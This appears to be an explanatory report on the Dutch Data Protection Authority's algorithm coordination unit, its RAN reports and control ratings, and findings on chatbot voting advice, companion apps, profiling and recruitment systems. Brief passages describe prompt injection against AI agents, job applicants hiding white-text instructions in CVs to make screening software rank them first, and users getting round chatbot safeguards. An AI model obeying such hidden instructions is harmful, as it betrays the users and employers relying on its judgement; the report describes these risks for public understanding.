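# The Dutch Data Protection Authority's algorithm coordination directorate and its reports on AI and algorithm risks

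## What is the algorithm coordination directorate, and what powers does it have?

The Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA) is a unit of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority. Its official English name is the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight. The AP set it up in January 2023, when the Dutch government made the AP the country's coordinating supervisor of algorithms. In that role, the AP looks for risks that cut across sectors and helps other regulators work together on them. The DCA publishes a periodic national report on those risks, the RAN. It cannot issue fines or order anyone to switch an algorithm off. The AP can do both, but only under privacy law. Much of the early argument about the DCA came from people confusing it with the AP.

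### Two laws and a register

The AP's own powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It covers everything an organisation does with personal data (information about an identifiable person), including feeding it to an algorithm. Organisations must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and in some cases they must be able to explain an automated decision. An algorithm that plans bridge maintenance falls outside the GDPR if it uses no personal data.

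The AI Act is a separate EU regulation that applies whether or not a system uses personal data. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning a few uses and setting the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must show beforehand that their systems meet requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, when the DCA was almost a year old. The Dutch government therefore designed the unit without knowing the Act's final requirements, and deliberately gave it none of the supervisory tasks the Act would create.

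The algorithm register is a public website where Dutch government bodies list the algorithms they use. Alexandra van Huffelen, then State Secretary for digitalisation, launched it in December 2022. It held 109 algorithms in February 2023 and more than 235 by December 2023. No law required government bodies to list their algorithms. Early in 2023, members of parliament pointed out that ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the national Court of Audit but had put only 28 in the register.

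### From the benefits scandal to a supervisor

The idea of an algorithm supervisor came out of the childcare-benefits scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefit and demanded back sums that many could not pay. It chose whom to check partly with a risk model that took nationality into account. In *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, a study by the consultancy Privacy Company for the interior ministry, Nas and Ouburg (2022) call the decision to set up a supervisor a direct result of public anger over the affair, which had also led to many motions in parliament. On 15 December 2021 the parties forming a new coalition promised that the state would have algorithms checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and that an algorithm supervisor would oversee the checks. They set aside money for the AP to take on this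 role.

The duties of such a supervisor were not worked out until 2022. In 2019 another consultancy, Hooghiemstra & Partners, had found no legal gaps in the existing regulators' powers over government algorithms and had advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. It reasoned that an algorithm is only a means by which a public body does its job, so whoever supervises the job already supervises the algorithm. The interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2022) recounted this advice in the letter to parliament of 22 December 2022 that founded the new function. The ministry did not dispute the finding, but said that the need for regulation had grown since 2019 and that the existing regulators needed help.

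### What the government chose and what it left out

Nas and Ouburg counted at least 22 regulators that already dealt with algorithms in some way, plus seven other interested bodies. The financial markets authority looks at trading algorithms, for instance, and the health inspectorate at algorithms in care. With so many regulators there was a risk of overlap in some places and of nobody looking in others. The study set out four ways to spend the first year's money:

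- improving cooperation and supporting the other regulators
- opening a desk for questions, complaints and signals
- training supervisors and setting up a dialogue with outside groups
- sharing knowledge with the public, through a new website and a database of Dutch cases

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior put these options to experts from regulators, ministries, universities, civil society and business in four sessions in November 2022. The experts preferred cooperation, combined with spotting risks and explaining the rules. Many said there could be no single supervisor for algorithms and AI, because judging a risk requires knowledge of the sector where it arises. The ministry followed that advice and started from the principle that existing regulators would keep all their powers.

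The complaints desk was dropped. Experts thought it would be costly and feared that another desk would add to people's confusion about where to go, creating a "lokettenjungle" (jungle of counters). Nas and Ouburg had assumed that the new supervisor would refer complaints elsewhere and handle none itself, though they also noted that a general desk would make it easier for people to get justice. The worry about confusion is reasonable, but the experts also observed that citizens see only the outcome of a decision and do not know that an algorithm played a part in it. Such people will struggle to work out which of 22 regulators to write to, and the founding plan did little to help them.

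In their study, Nas and Ouburg warned that a million euros would bring no visible improvement in the supervision of algorithms in the first year, because most of the money would go into building knowledge and closer cooperation among existing regulators. They also noted that most of the activities they proposed for later years would need new policy rules or legislation. Their judgement was fairly informed, since the lead author had worked at the AP for twelve years and the AP commented on drafts, but they did not interview staff at the AP or the other regulators.

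### The three tasks

The ministry and the AP agreed on three tasks for the DCA for 2023, and a year later they agreed on additions to each. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken (2023) set out the additions in a letter of 21 December 2023. In May of that year, 36 experts had advised that the DCA should stick to its existing goals, which they considered ambitious enough for its budget.

**Signalling risks.** The DCA collects signals of possible problems from regulators, researchers, interest groups and others, analyses what they have in common and publishes the result. It looks especially for discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency. It does not have to investigate individual cases. A signal can lead to an investigation by the regulator with the relevant powers, or it can go to a ministry that is drafting policy. In 2023 the unit built up a network for this work and started the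 RAN. For 2024 it undertook to set up a structure for other regulators to pass on signals unprompted, and to widen its team's expertise.

To strengthen cooperation between regulators, the DCA organises meetings, supports existing groups and looks for areas that fall between regulators' remits. An informal working group of supervisors on AI had existed since 2020, and the AP shared a platform, the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (SDT), with the consumer, financial markets and media authorities. The DCA worked through both, and the SDT gained a section for algorithms and AI. The 2024 addition returned to the complaints question on a smaller scale. The DCA would list the places where people could already report a problem with an algorithm, find out whether people managed to find them, and look at how regulators referred people to one another.

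**Joint explanation of norms.** Several laws can apply to one algorithm, and companies and municipalities want to know what those laws require in practice. The DCA encourages regulators to explain shared rules in the same way and gives an overview of the laws and standards that apply. It can help regulators align their interpretations of a rule if they cooperate, but it cannot impose one on them. In 2023, much of this work was advising ministries on new rules, including the AI Act. For 2024, the ministry added the tasks of providing plain information for people who use algorithms or may be harmed by them, and connecting Dutch supervision with international treaties and standards.

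The founding letter also suggested that the unit might monitor whether public bodies filled in the algorithm register, or whether they carried out human-rights assessments before using an algorithm. A year later the Ministry of the Interior was still exploring these tasks, and had tied any requirement to register algorithms to the AI Act.

### Money and posts

The DCA's budget was 1 million euros in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, with 3 million planned for 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026. The money reaches the AP through the justice ministry, while the interior ministry acts as client and agrees on the goals. The AP is legally independent in how it carries them out, but the interior ministry still helps set the agenda of a unit whose work covers the ministry's own algorithms.

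Nas and Ouburg roughly estimate that a million euros pays for about 6.5 full-time posts at a fairly senior civil-service grade. At that rate, the DCA could afford six or seven people in 2023, its first year, 13 in 2024 and about 23 from 2026. A bigger team in 2023 would have needed cheaper posts or money from elsewhere in the AP. The unit was small compared with the 22 regulators, and the founding letter included the experts' advice to manage expectations accordingly.

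From 2023 the AP received a separate 2.61 million euros a year to strengthen its GDPR supervision of algorithms. Nas and Ouburg say this was for supervising the government's use of personal data in algorithms, while the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken described it more broadly, as covering algorithms that use personal data. The money came from a programme for improving public services that followed the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal. In the first year, this funding was more than two and a half times the new funding for coordination, although the coordinating unit got most of the attention in parliament.

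### Who can act, and under which law

Under the GDPR, the AP can investigate an organisation, explain what the law requires of it, issue a warning, halt data processing or impose a fine. It can also order an organisation to correct a violation, with a periodic penalty if it fails to comply. These powers did not come with the new task, and the DCA does not have them as a coordinator.

The case of DUO, the agency that pays out Dutch student finance, shows how this works. DUO used an algorithm to detect fraud with student grants, and in June 2023 the government wrote to parliament about the disproportionate number of students with a migration background in DUO's fraud checks. An algorithm that picks out individual students processes personal data, so the GDPR applied. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken reported that the AP had taken action on that basis. The AP was acting as the privacy regulator,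 with powers it had held before the DCA existed. In its coordinating role, the DCA can tell other regulators that a fraud model seems to single out one group, and ask whether similar models are running in their sectors. If the algorithm had scored buildings and used no personal data, the AP would have had nothing to enforce. The case would have gone to the regulator for that sector, if there was one.

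Other regulators have similar powers in their own fields. The consumer authority can act when a company uses an algorithm to mislead customers, and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) can supervise algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and safe. Sometimes two regulators have authority over the same case. If a hospital uses an AI system that processes patients' data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may be able to act, and they have to agree who does what.

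### The dispute of 2023

The lower house's digital affairs committee debated the founding letter on 15 February 2023, and members from both coalition and opposition parties criticised it (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK called the new body a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted one that would enter organisations and demand to see what was on their computers.

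Evert Jan Slootweg of the Christian Democrats (CDA) suggested that the directorate was perhaps closer to an expertise centre for improving cooperation. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party used the same term and wondered whether the Court of Audit would be a more logical place for it, since the court's auditors actually look inside algorithms.

Van Huffelen answered that the AP did have enforcement powers. It could investigate and fine wherever an algorithm processed personal data, and it had already fined the tax authority. When pressed further, she acknowledged that broader supervision of algorithms had no legal basis yet. She also told Slootweg that organisations did not have to check a new algorithm with the AP before using it.

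In *Motie van het lid Leijten*, tabled on 28 March, Leijten (2023) stated that the AP was no algorithm supervisor and would have to function as an "expertise centre". She asked the government to equip it to supervise the working, use and content of algorithms. In the plenary record, the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Van Huffelen advised against the motion, saying this was already going to happen, since the AP had received money for it and the DCA would work with other regulators. The motion then appeared on the voting list in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*.

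The State Secretary's reply was correct for the AP as privacy regulator, but Leijten's text was not limited to personal data. Two months later, in a letter of 24 May, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken (2023) gave a narrower answer. It wrote that the AP supervises compliance with data protection law, and has enough expertise for that, but does not supervise everything to do with AI and algorithms. On this point Leijten had been more accurate than the State Secretary. But Leijten had overstated the limits on the AP's powers in February when she said it could not take an algorithm out of use, because the AP can halt the processing where personal data is involved.

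The May letter also stated that the AP cannot overrule other regulators on algorithms. Members had asked about its "doorzettingsmacht", the power to cast the deciding vote when regulators disagree. Each regulator decides for itself how to use its powers, and the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken pointed to the SDT and existing agreements between regulators for resolving differences. Labour's Kathmann had asked in February what would happen if another regulator refused to cooperate; under this arrangement, the DCA can only try to persuade it.

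There were reasons not to give the AP a deciding vote. It would have put a privacy regulator in charge of questions about financial markets or medical safety, which others know more about, and it would have needed a new law while the AI Act was still under negotiation. But without that vote, if a harmful algorithm used no personal data and did not clearly fall under any other regulator, the DCA could only report the gap. The plans for 2024 doubled the unit's budget but did not change that limit.

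## How does the directorate produce its reports and rate the control of risks?

The DCA reports gaps in supervision mainly through the RAN, which the AP describes as half-yearly. Editions open with key messages (eleven in edition 6), then cover recent developments, policy and a few themes that change each time. Recent editions also contain the control overview, a table in which the AP rates how well the Netherlands is managing algorithms and AI.

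### The six editions

| Edition | Date | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | Algorithms in law enforcement, payments and social benefits |
| 2 | December 2023 | Generative AI and the large models behind it; algorithms at work; algorithms in education |
| 3 | July 2024 | AI and the supply of information in a democracy; democratic control of AI; profiling and random samples |
| 4 | February 2025 | Fundamental rights; chatbot apps as friends and therapists; AI literacy |
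| 5 | July 2025 | Emotion recognition; registering algorithms |
| 6 | February 2026 | Systemic risks; AI in recruitment |

The list of past editions at the back of edition 6 misprints the date of edition 2 as December 2024. The cover of edition 2 is dated autumn 2023, and edition 3 followed in July 2024. The *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) dates edition 4 to 12 February 2025.

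The report's title has changed twice. The first edition was called *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), or "algorithm risks report". The AP added AI to the title in edition 2, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023). It kept that name for the next two editions, and published edition 3 in English as *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024). By edition 6, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the AP had dropped "risks" from the title. In that edition, it writes that algorithms can also strengthen public values and fundamental rights, although supervision concentrates on the risks.

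Edition 6 has February 2026 on its cover, but the AP published it on 5 March, according to *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into risks and discriminatory use of artificial intelligence* by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. *AI-Impactbarometer op rood* (Visser, 2026) supports that date. The trade publication Computable ran it the same day, with a headline about the AP demanding quick action from the cabinet. Some accounts give 16 March, which is too late for the first release.

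No seventh edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the nine months since the sixth are already the longest gap in the series. The AP has continued to publish about algorithms in other forms. In April it released a survey in which nearly two in five respondents did not know of their right to human intervention in important automated decisions, as PPC Land reported in *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). In October, after examining a sample of debt collection agencies, it warned of possible risks in their use of AI. Some agencies used AI to estimate their chances of recovering a debt, and some used it to search registers and the internet for information about debtors, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026).

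### What gets into an edition

The RAN covers risks from AI and algorithms that can affect individuals, groups or society as a whole, according to *In het kort* (2025), the AP's summary of edition 4. It includes systems regardless of technique, and edition 6 covers everything from a single algorithm with fixed decision rules to neural networks. A system does not have to use personal data to be included. For example, edition 6 discusses algorithmic trading in financial markets.

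The AP's terms have been less consistent than its test. In edition 3, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), the AP used "AI system" for simple static algorithms as well as self-learning ones, but a box in the same edition excluded simple software whose rules are written entirely by people. Edition 6 uses "algorithms and AI" instead, which avoids this inconsistency.

This test excludes very little, because almost any system that deals with people could affect somebody, and the test does not specify how likely or serious the effect must be. The directorate therefore selects systems mostly by judgement. Edition 3 had a one-page overview with headings that translate as "Which AI systems stood out?" and "Which risks catch the eye?" Six systems stood out that summer, including cameras that monitor customers in supermarkets and gyms, and a machine-learning filter for welfare applications.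 These were not necessarily the six most harmful systems in the country.

The AP says it drew on its network of regulators, desk research, and conversations with Dutch and international organisations for edition 6. For edition 2 it also surveyed other regulators. Occasionally another body writes part of the text. For example, in edition 6, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, wrote a box on recruitment.

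Edition 6 has 185 notes, so readers can trace much of the desk research. In the chapter on recent developments, many notes refer to news reports and company announcements, and some refer to academic papers and surveys. One source on "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated content) is an episode of the American comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*, and another note refers to a working paper by economists on how people use ChatGPT.

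News reports cover problems that researchers have not had time to study. But they include only cases that journalists have found, and many of the cases in edition 6 come from abroad, such as the lawsuit that an American teenager's parents brought against OpenAI after their son's suicide. These cases are relevant because Dutch people use the same products, but they do not show how often harm occurs in the Netherlands. The AP expects the real number of incidents affecting mental health to be higher than the visible number.

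The AP fills part of the gap with surveys by others. In edition 3, it used an Ipsos poll of 23,685 people in 32 countries. In the Netherlands, 36% of respondents agreed that products and services with AI have more benefits than drawbacks, down from 43% a year earlier and the lowest share of any country. The AP also cited research by the bank ABN AMRO, which found that more than half of Dutch companies worried about the effect of AI on their cybersecurity, up from less than a quarter a year earlier.

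The AP does some of its own research. For edition 3 it studied democratic control of algorithms in municipalities, with survey questions about how well municipal organisations knew their own systems and whether councillors thought they knew enough about AI. For edition 4 it tested nine chatbot apps and recorded, among other things, whether each referred a user in crisis to official help. For edition 6 it examined the voting advice that chatbots gave around the 2025 general election.

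These studies are more direct evidence than news reports, though the AP sometimes draws broader conclusions from them than they support. In a February 2025 paper, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) based most of its advice on the municipal study and stated that many of the conclusions also apply to regional and national government. That is plausible, but a study of municipalities cannot establish it.

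### The control overview

The control overview seems to date from edition 4. The one-page overview in edition 3 listed six systems, eight risks and nine recommendations, but gave no ratings. The newer table divides the subject into nine control pillars and rates each one as "on course" (green), "needs attention" (light pink), "needs heightened attention" (purple) or "insufficient progress" (dark purple).

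The ratings for edition 5 below are the ones that the AP reprinted in edition 6 for comparison.

| Control pillar | Edition 4 (Feb 2025) | Edition 5 (July 2025) | Edition 6 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development and volatility of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and manageability of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
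| National AI ecosystem | Needs attention | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Harmonised and practical standards | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
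| Insight into incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Five of the nine pillars had the same rating in all three editions. Two pillars had the lowest rating in edition 4, two in edition 5 and four in edition 6.

The rating for supervision fell the most. It went from on course in February 2025 to needing attention in July, then dropped two levels at once while regulators were still waiting for their powers under new legislation. The rating for standards rose one level in July 2025 and later fell back. Registration dropped to the lowest rating in July and stayed there, and incident reporting had the lowest rating throughout.

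The rating for the national AI ecosystem was the only one to rise in edition 6. The AP attributes the rise to investment, new initiatives and the opportunities offered by the Dutch "AI factory", a planned computing and expertise centre. In edition 3, the AP had written of an ecosystem for both developing and controlling AI systems, but these reasons mostly concern development. They are weak evidence of better control, since more investment could just as well mean more systems to supervise.

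Waag lists an "AI-Impactbarometer" among the contents of the *Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland* (RAN), and Visser reported in a Computable headline that the barometer was on red. The control overview's colour key has no red, so the barometer is probably a separate gauge.

### Criteria, a rising bar and a stake in the outcome

The AP does not print enough information with these ratings for an outsider to reproduce them. Edition 6 gives a sentence or two of explanation for each pillar. Neither the note under the table nor the explanatory page at the back gives criteria or thresholds, or says who decided on a rating and how. Registration comes closest to being measurable, because anyone can count the entries in the algorithm register. But there is no figure for the total number of government algorithms to compare that count with, and the AP does not state what share would put the pillar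 on course.

In February 2025, the AP rated the pillar that covers public trust as on course, about seven months after it had reported that the Dutch were the most sceptical among 32 nations. Edition 6 still rates the pillar as on course, but the explanation beside the rating describes trust as fragile. The pillar also covers attention and knowledge, so growing attention to the risks may have offset low trust. If so, others could check the rating only if the AP published how it weighs the parts.

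The scale also mixes two kinds of judgement. According to the note, the overview shows the current state of control, while the colours indicate progress, partly compared with the previous overview. A pillar where control is poor but improving quickly could reasonably get a better rating than one where control is mediocre and not improving. Readers cannot tell from the label "insufficient progress" how well risks are currently controlled.

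In the same note, the AP writes that AI is driving a broad social transition that places higher demands on the level of control every year. The ratings therefore measure control against a rising standard, and the AP does not publish the level of that standard. Raising the standard seems sensible, because supervision that was good enough for the chatbots of 2023 may be too weak for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. But it means that the table does not show whether control got better or worse in absolute terms.

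The AP rated governance and auditing as needing heightened attention in all three editions. If the standard rose over that period, organisations probably improved somewhat to keep the same rating, which would fit the AP's comment that initiatives in this area are increasing. Registration's rating fell one step, which could mean that transparency declined or that it improved too slowly. Incident reporting has had the lowest possible rating throughout, so even less can be inferred about whether it improved or declined.

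The AP also has a stake in the ratings because it belongs to the system of supervision it is rating. The pillar on frameworks and powers concerns the AP's own position, and a low rating there supports its request in edition 6 that the new cabinet invest in the capacity of regulators. That pillar covers only what the government gives regulators to work with, and none of the other eight rates how well regulators use the powers they already have. Collecting signals of problems is one of the DCA's tasks, but the explanation for the poor rating on incidents mentions only that incidents stay hidden, too few lessons are drawn from them, and preparation for future reporting duties is falling short.

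The ratings may still be right. The AP rated supervision as on course in February 2025, when a gloomier rating would have served its interests just as well, and it admits in edition 6 that its view is incomplete in many areas and that the report may contain errors or omissions. It also says the RAN is meant to inform people, give insight and put subjects on the agenda, which takes less precision than an audit. Published criteria would still help, as would a second set of ratings from a body with less at stake, such as the Court of Audit.

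## What have the reports found about generative AI and other systems?

The AP first gave advice on generative AI in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. It ranked intelligent chatbots among the main risks, alongside organisations' poor understanding of the algorithms they already had. Computable reported that the AP advised organisations to hold back as long as they could not control the risks well enough, and to pause when in doubt.

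In *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) described large companies rushing generative AI products to market and then hastily repairing or withdrawing them. In a chapter on information in a democracy, it noted that platforms were already using AI to filter and rank what people saw, and that anyone could now use generative AI to produce disinformation in bulk. The models also produced errors and stereotypes without anyone intending it. The AP wanted people to be able to trace where content came from, but it admitted that the effect of AI on democracy was hard to measure.

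The sixth edition of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes AI-made images and songs about politicians and asylum centres that circulated around the parliamentary election of October 2025, often without a label. The AP took this evidence from journalists and a tracking project. One of the news reports it cited, by the public broadcaster NOS, concluded that nobody could prove the images had directly influenced the vote.

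### Voting advice from chatbots

The AP has better evidence on voting advice because it ran its own test. It used statements from two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to build voter profiles that each matched a particular party. It then asked four chatbots for the three parties that best fitted each profile, and compared their answers with the matching party. The AP tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and made 200 profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025).

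A week before the vote, the AP announced in *AP warns* (2025) that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have put one of those two first about 13% of the time. BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never came first, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*. The chatbots recommended one party for most progressive profiles and another for most conservative profiles, and hardly ever recommended a party in the centre, a pattern the AP calls a vacuum-cleaner effect.

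This is strong evidence that the chatbots gave bad advice to invented voters with tidy views. Real voters hold mixtures of views and ask vaguer questions. The test does not show how the chatbots would have advised them, though it is hard to see why the advice would have been better. The test also does not measure how many people took such advice. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34, and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over, were likely to ask AI for it. The test's percentages describe the chatbots as they were in October 2025, and their makers have since updated them.

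The makers had said they were taking measures to stop their chatbots giving voting advice, but the AP found that these measures often failed. Van der Burgt of the AP told Euronews that chatbots already refused some requests about mental health and improvised weapons, and should also refuse to give voting advice.

Websites built to give AI voting advice drew complaints before the municipal elections of March 2026. Written answers to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), mention one such site that ran on the chatbot Claude, and a regional broadcaster's report about a voting aid that recommended parties that were not standing.

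### Companion apps and children

For edition 4, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) tested friendship and therapy apps and judged them to be lacking in nuance and harmful. The test showed how the apps replied to someone in difficulty, but it could not measure how many users were harmed or felt better after talking to one.

A year later, the AP concluded that use of these apps seemed to have grown and that children were not well enough protected. It relied mostly on research by others. In a British study, 64% of all children and 71% of vulnerable children used AI chatbots. About a quarter of the vulnerable group would rather talk to a chatbot than to a person, and 23% used one because they had nobody else. The only Dutch figure is older. Statistics Netherlands reported in 2024 that 34% of those aged 12 to 18 used chatbots.

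The AP also explained why companion apps may be habit-forming. Some reward frequent use with new features, such as video calls or conversations on more intimate subjects, and their tone grows more personal over time. Teenagers are more sensitive to such rewards than adults, and younger children are more likely to believe what they read. In one survey, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted information from an AI companion, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. These findings make harm plausible, but the figures do not measure it.

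Companies had responded to some of the criticism. OpenAI changed ChatGPT after complaints about people using it for therapy, and Meta announced safer conversations for children. The AP doubted that these changes would be enough, since users could often get around the safeguards and some companies were adding sexually explicit features at the same time.

### AI agents

AI agents can operate a browser or make a payment, but in the winter of 2025–26 the AP considered most uses experimental. It cited a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 organisations, most of which were trying agents out. It also suspected that some products sold as agents were ordinary chatbots.

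In edition 6, the AP argued that the features that make AI agents useful also make them risky, though it did not test any agents itself. For example, an agent has to read its user's calendar to book a haircut. If it can also spend money or delete files, a mistake could send a payment to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot's mistake would only produce a wrong sentence. Outsiders can exploit the same access through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. The AP saw no robust solution to prompt injection, and suggested limiting agents' access to outside sources and giving each agent one specific task.

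Early in 2026 the authority warned the public about the security risks of agents such as OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that was quickly gaining users. The government referred to the warning in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), and added that it can become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does.

### Profiling and the random sample

Many of the systems in the RAN are much simpler than a chatbot. Fraud-detection systems, for instance, select people for an agency to check. In edition 3, the AP named discrimination and too much trust in the algorithm as two main risks of these systems, and recommended that organisations also check some people at random.

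An agency finds violations only among the people it checks. If an algorithm chooses everyone it checks, the agency cannot tell how many violations it missed or whether the algorithm did better than chance. It may also find many violations in one group only because it checked that group more.

A hypothetical example shows what a random sample adds. An agency pays grants to 10,000 people, 2,000 in group A and 8,000 in group B. It checks 1,000 people chosen by its algorithm and another 1,000 chosen at random.

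| Hypothetical results | Chosen by algorithm | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| People checked in group A | 800 | 200 |
| People checked in group B | 200 | 800 |
| Violations found in group A | 80 | 12 |
| Violations found in group B | 20 | 48 |
| Checks that found a violation | 10% | 6% |

With only the first column, the agency would see that four-fifths of the violations it found came from group A. If staff concluded that group A breaks the rules more often, they would check it even more. The random sample found violations at the same rate, 6%, in both groups, although the algorithm had selected 40% of group A and only 2.5% of group B. The sample also suggests that there are about 600 violations among all 10,000 people, so the algorithm missed roughly 500. The agency also needs the sample to know that the algorithm beats chance, with violations among 10% of the people it selected compared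 with 6% of those in the sample.

The method has limits. With only twelve violations among 200 people, the true rate in group A could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, so small groups need larger samples. Inspectors also have to treat both sets of files alike, which is difficult if they know which ones the algorithm flagged. Random checks take staff time and burden people whom nobody suspects. A random sample also does not show whether the law allows an agency to use a particular characteristic for selection. The AP acknowledged that the right set-up differs from case to case and recommended considering the method in many cases.

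The tax authority uses more than a hundred selection models, partly to decide which tax returns to examine. When the AP investigated them in 2025 as privacy regulator, it found that staff had based many of the selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded their reasons. Only a small share of the models had gone through a privacy assessment, and for some of them the tax authority did not know whether a human was involved in the decision. The AP asked the tax authority for a plan to make the models comply with the law.

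### Debt collectors

The AP found a similar kind of selection in its October 2026 sample of debt collection agencies. Some agencies use systems that select whom staff should approach first, based on place of residence, credit score and payment history, according to Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026). Nieuws.nl reported that others search for bank details or social media activity. The AP warned of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, and board member Katja Mur said debt collection can have serious consequences for people. The AP wants every important decision to involve a person who can be held accountable for the outcome.

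The sample shows that agencies use AI in these ways, but without a published sample size or error rate, it does not show how common the practice is or how often it goes wrong. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published in the 2023–24 session, the government had already acknowledged risks from AI in debt collection, so the sample mainly adds examples of actual use.

The DCA may not have carried out this work, so the sample should not count as one of its findings. Nieuws.nl attributes the work to the AP as a whole and does not mention the directorate. Debt collectors process personal data, so the AP could have examined them as the privacy regulator.

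### Emotion recognition

Edition 5, from July 2025, covered systems that infer emotions from signals such as a face or a voice. The AP called this use of AI dubious and risky. The basic problem is that the same signal can have several causes. People raise their voices when they are angry, but also when they are excited or on a bad phone line, so a system can measure the volume correctly and still misjudge the emotion.

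The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, including in job interviews. In edition 6, the AP explained that the ban exists because the technology has a weak scientific basis and risks producing discriminatory results. It gave the example of a tool that supposedly detects lies from an applicant's facial expressions.

### Recruitment

Software that analyses what applicants say or how they play a game remains legal, subject to conditions. In edition 6, the AP demanded that providers of recruitment systems establish that a system helps to select the most suitable candidate and how it does so, make sure that it does not discriminate, and be able to explain to a candidate how it reached its result.

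A system could meet one of these demands and fail the others. One that rejects applicants at random might treat all groups equally but wouldn't help find the best candidate. An accurate system might still be impossible to explain.

The AP also wants the whole procedure to meet these demands, because small biases can build up from one stage to the next. In a hypothetical four-stage procedure, if members of one group passed each stage at 90% of everyone else's rate, they would pass all four at about 66% of everyone else's rate. The AP did not measure such a build-up in any real procedure.

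It drew its evidence for the separate stages mostly from others:

- **Job advertisements.** The Dutch human rights institute ruled that Meta's advertising algorithm discriminated, because it showed vacancies for stereotypically male and female jobs disproportionately to men and women respectively.
- **Filtering of CVs.** A score can depend on trivial details such as the file format or whether the CV has a LinkedIn link. Some applicants now hide white text in their CVs that instructs the software to rank them first.
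- **Video interviews.** A system trained mainly on English speech may give a lower score to someone whose accent it does not recognise well.

The AP uses evidence more loosely in places. To show that AI-written job advertisements may contain bias, it cites an Amazon tool that favoured male candidates after being trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The example shows that bias in data can carry over into a system, but it is weak evidence of bias in advertisements.

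Game-based assessments record how a candidate plays a short game and convert this into a score for traits such as risk-taking. Many Dutch organisations use them as a first filter, especially for jobs that require lower or intermediate vocational training. One bus company considers applicants for a driver's job only if they complete a game in which they spot fish and birds. A municipality uses a game to sort applicants into high, medium and low fit, and staff look at the low-fit group before rejecting them. The game's provider claims that the traits are innate and change only slowly, so it expects almost the same score from a second attempt. An applicant who disagrees with the result therefore has little chance of overturning it.

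Providers present these games as more inclusive than traditional selection, but the AP found no scientific consensus on this. People with disabilities, weak digital skills or a slow internet connection can be at a disadvantage. The AP argues that applicants should be able to refuse a game without losing their chance at the job.

The AP tried out an assessment to see what candidates and employers each learn from it. It invented a vacancy for a sales manager and three candidates, who took tests of verbal, numerical and inductive reasoning and of behaviour at work. Each candidate received a five-page report with nine personal traits and a sentence about each reasoning test, but no mention of the job. The employer received 26 pages on each candidate, with a profile score and a judgement on each skill the job required, and a list ranking all three.

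One candidate's report described above-average cognitive abilities, while the employer saw a profile score of 53%. The employer's report also rated the candidate two out of five for showing understanding and listed this as a pitfall with limited room for development. The candidate could hardly challenge a judgement that only the employer had seen. Even the employer could not work out how the separate tests contributed to the profile score, and the ranking had no margin of error.

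The test covered one product and three invented candidates, so it shows that such a gap exists but not that it is typical. It also does not show whether the product is accurate or fair. The AP writes that a regulator would have to run many similar and different profiles through a system and get deeper access than an employer has to find that out. Some providers sell only to organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so a regulator cannot simply buy their products to examine them.

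### Systemic risk

In edition 6, the AP uses "systemic risk" to mean a threat to society as a whole, such as a failure that spreads through the financial system, health care or the electricity grid. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for general-purpose models above a certain level of computing power. The AP considers this too limited, because a simple algorithm can also cause widespread damage if many organisations use it or connect their systems to it.

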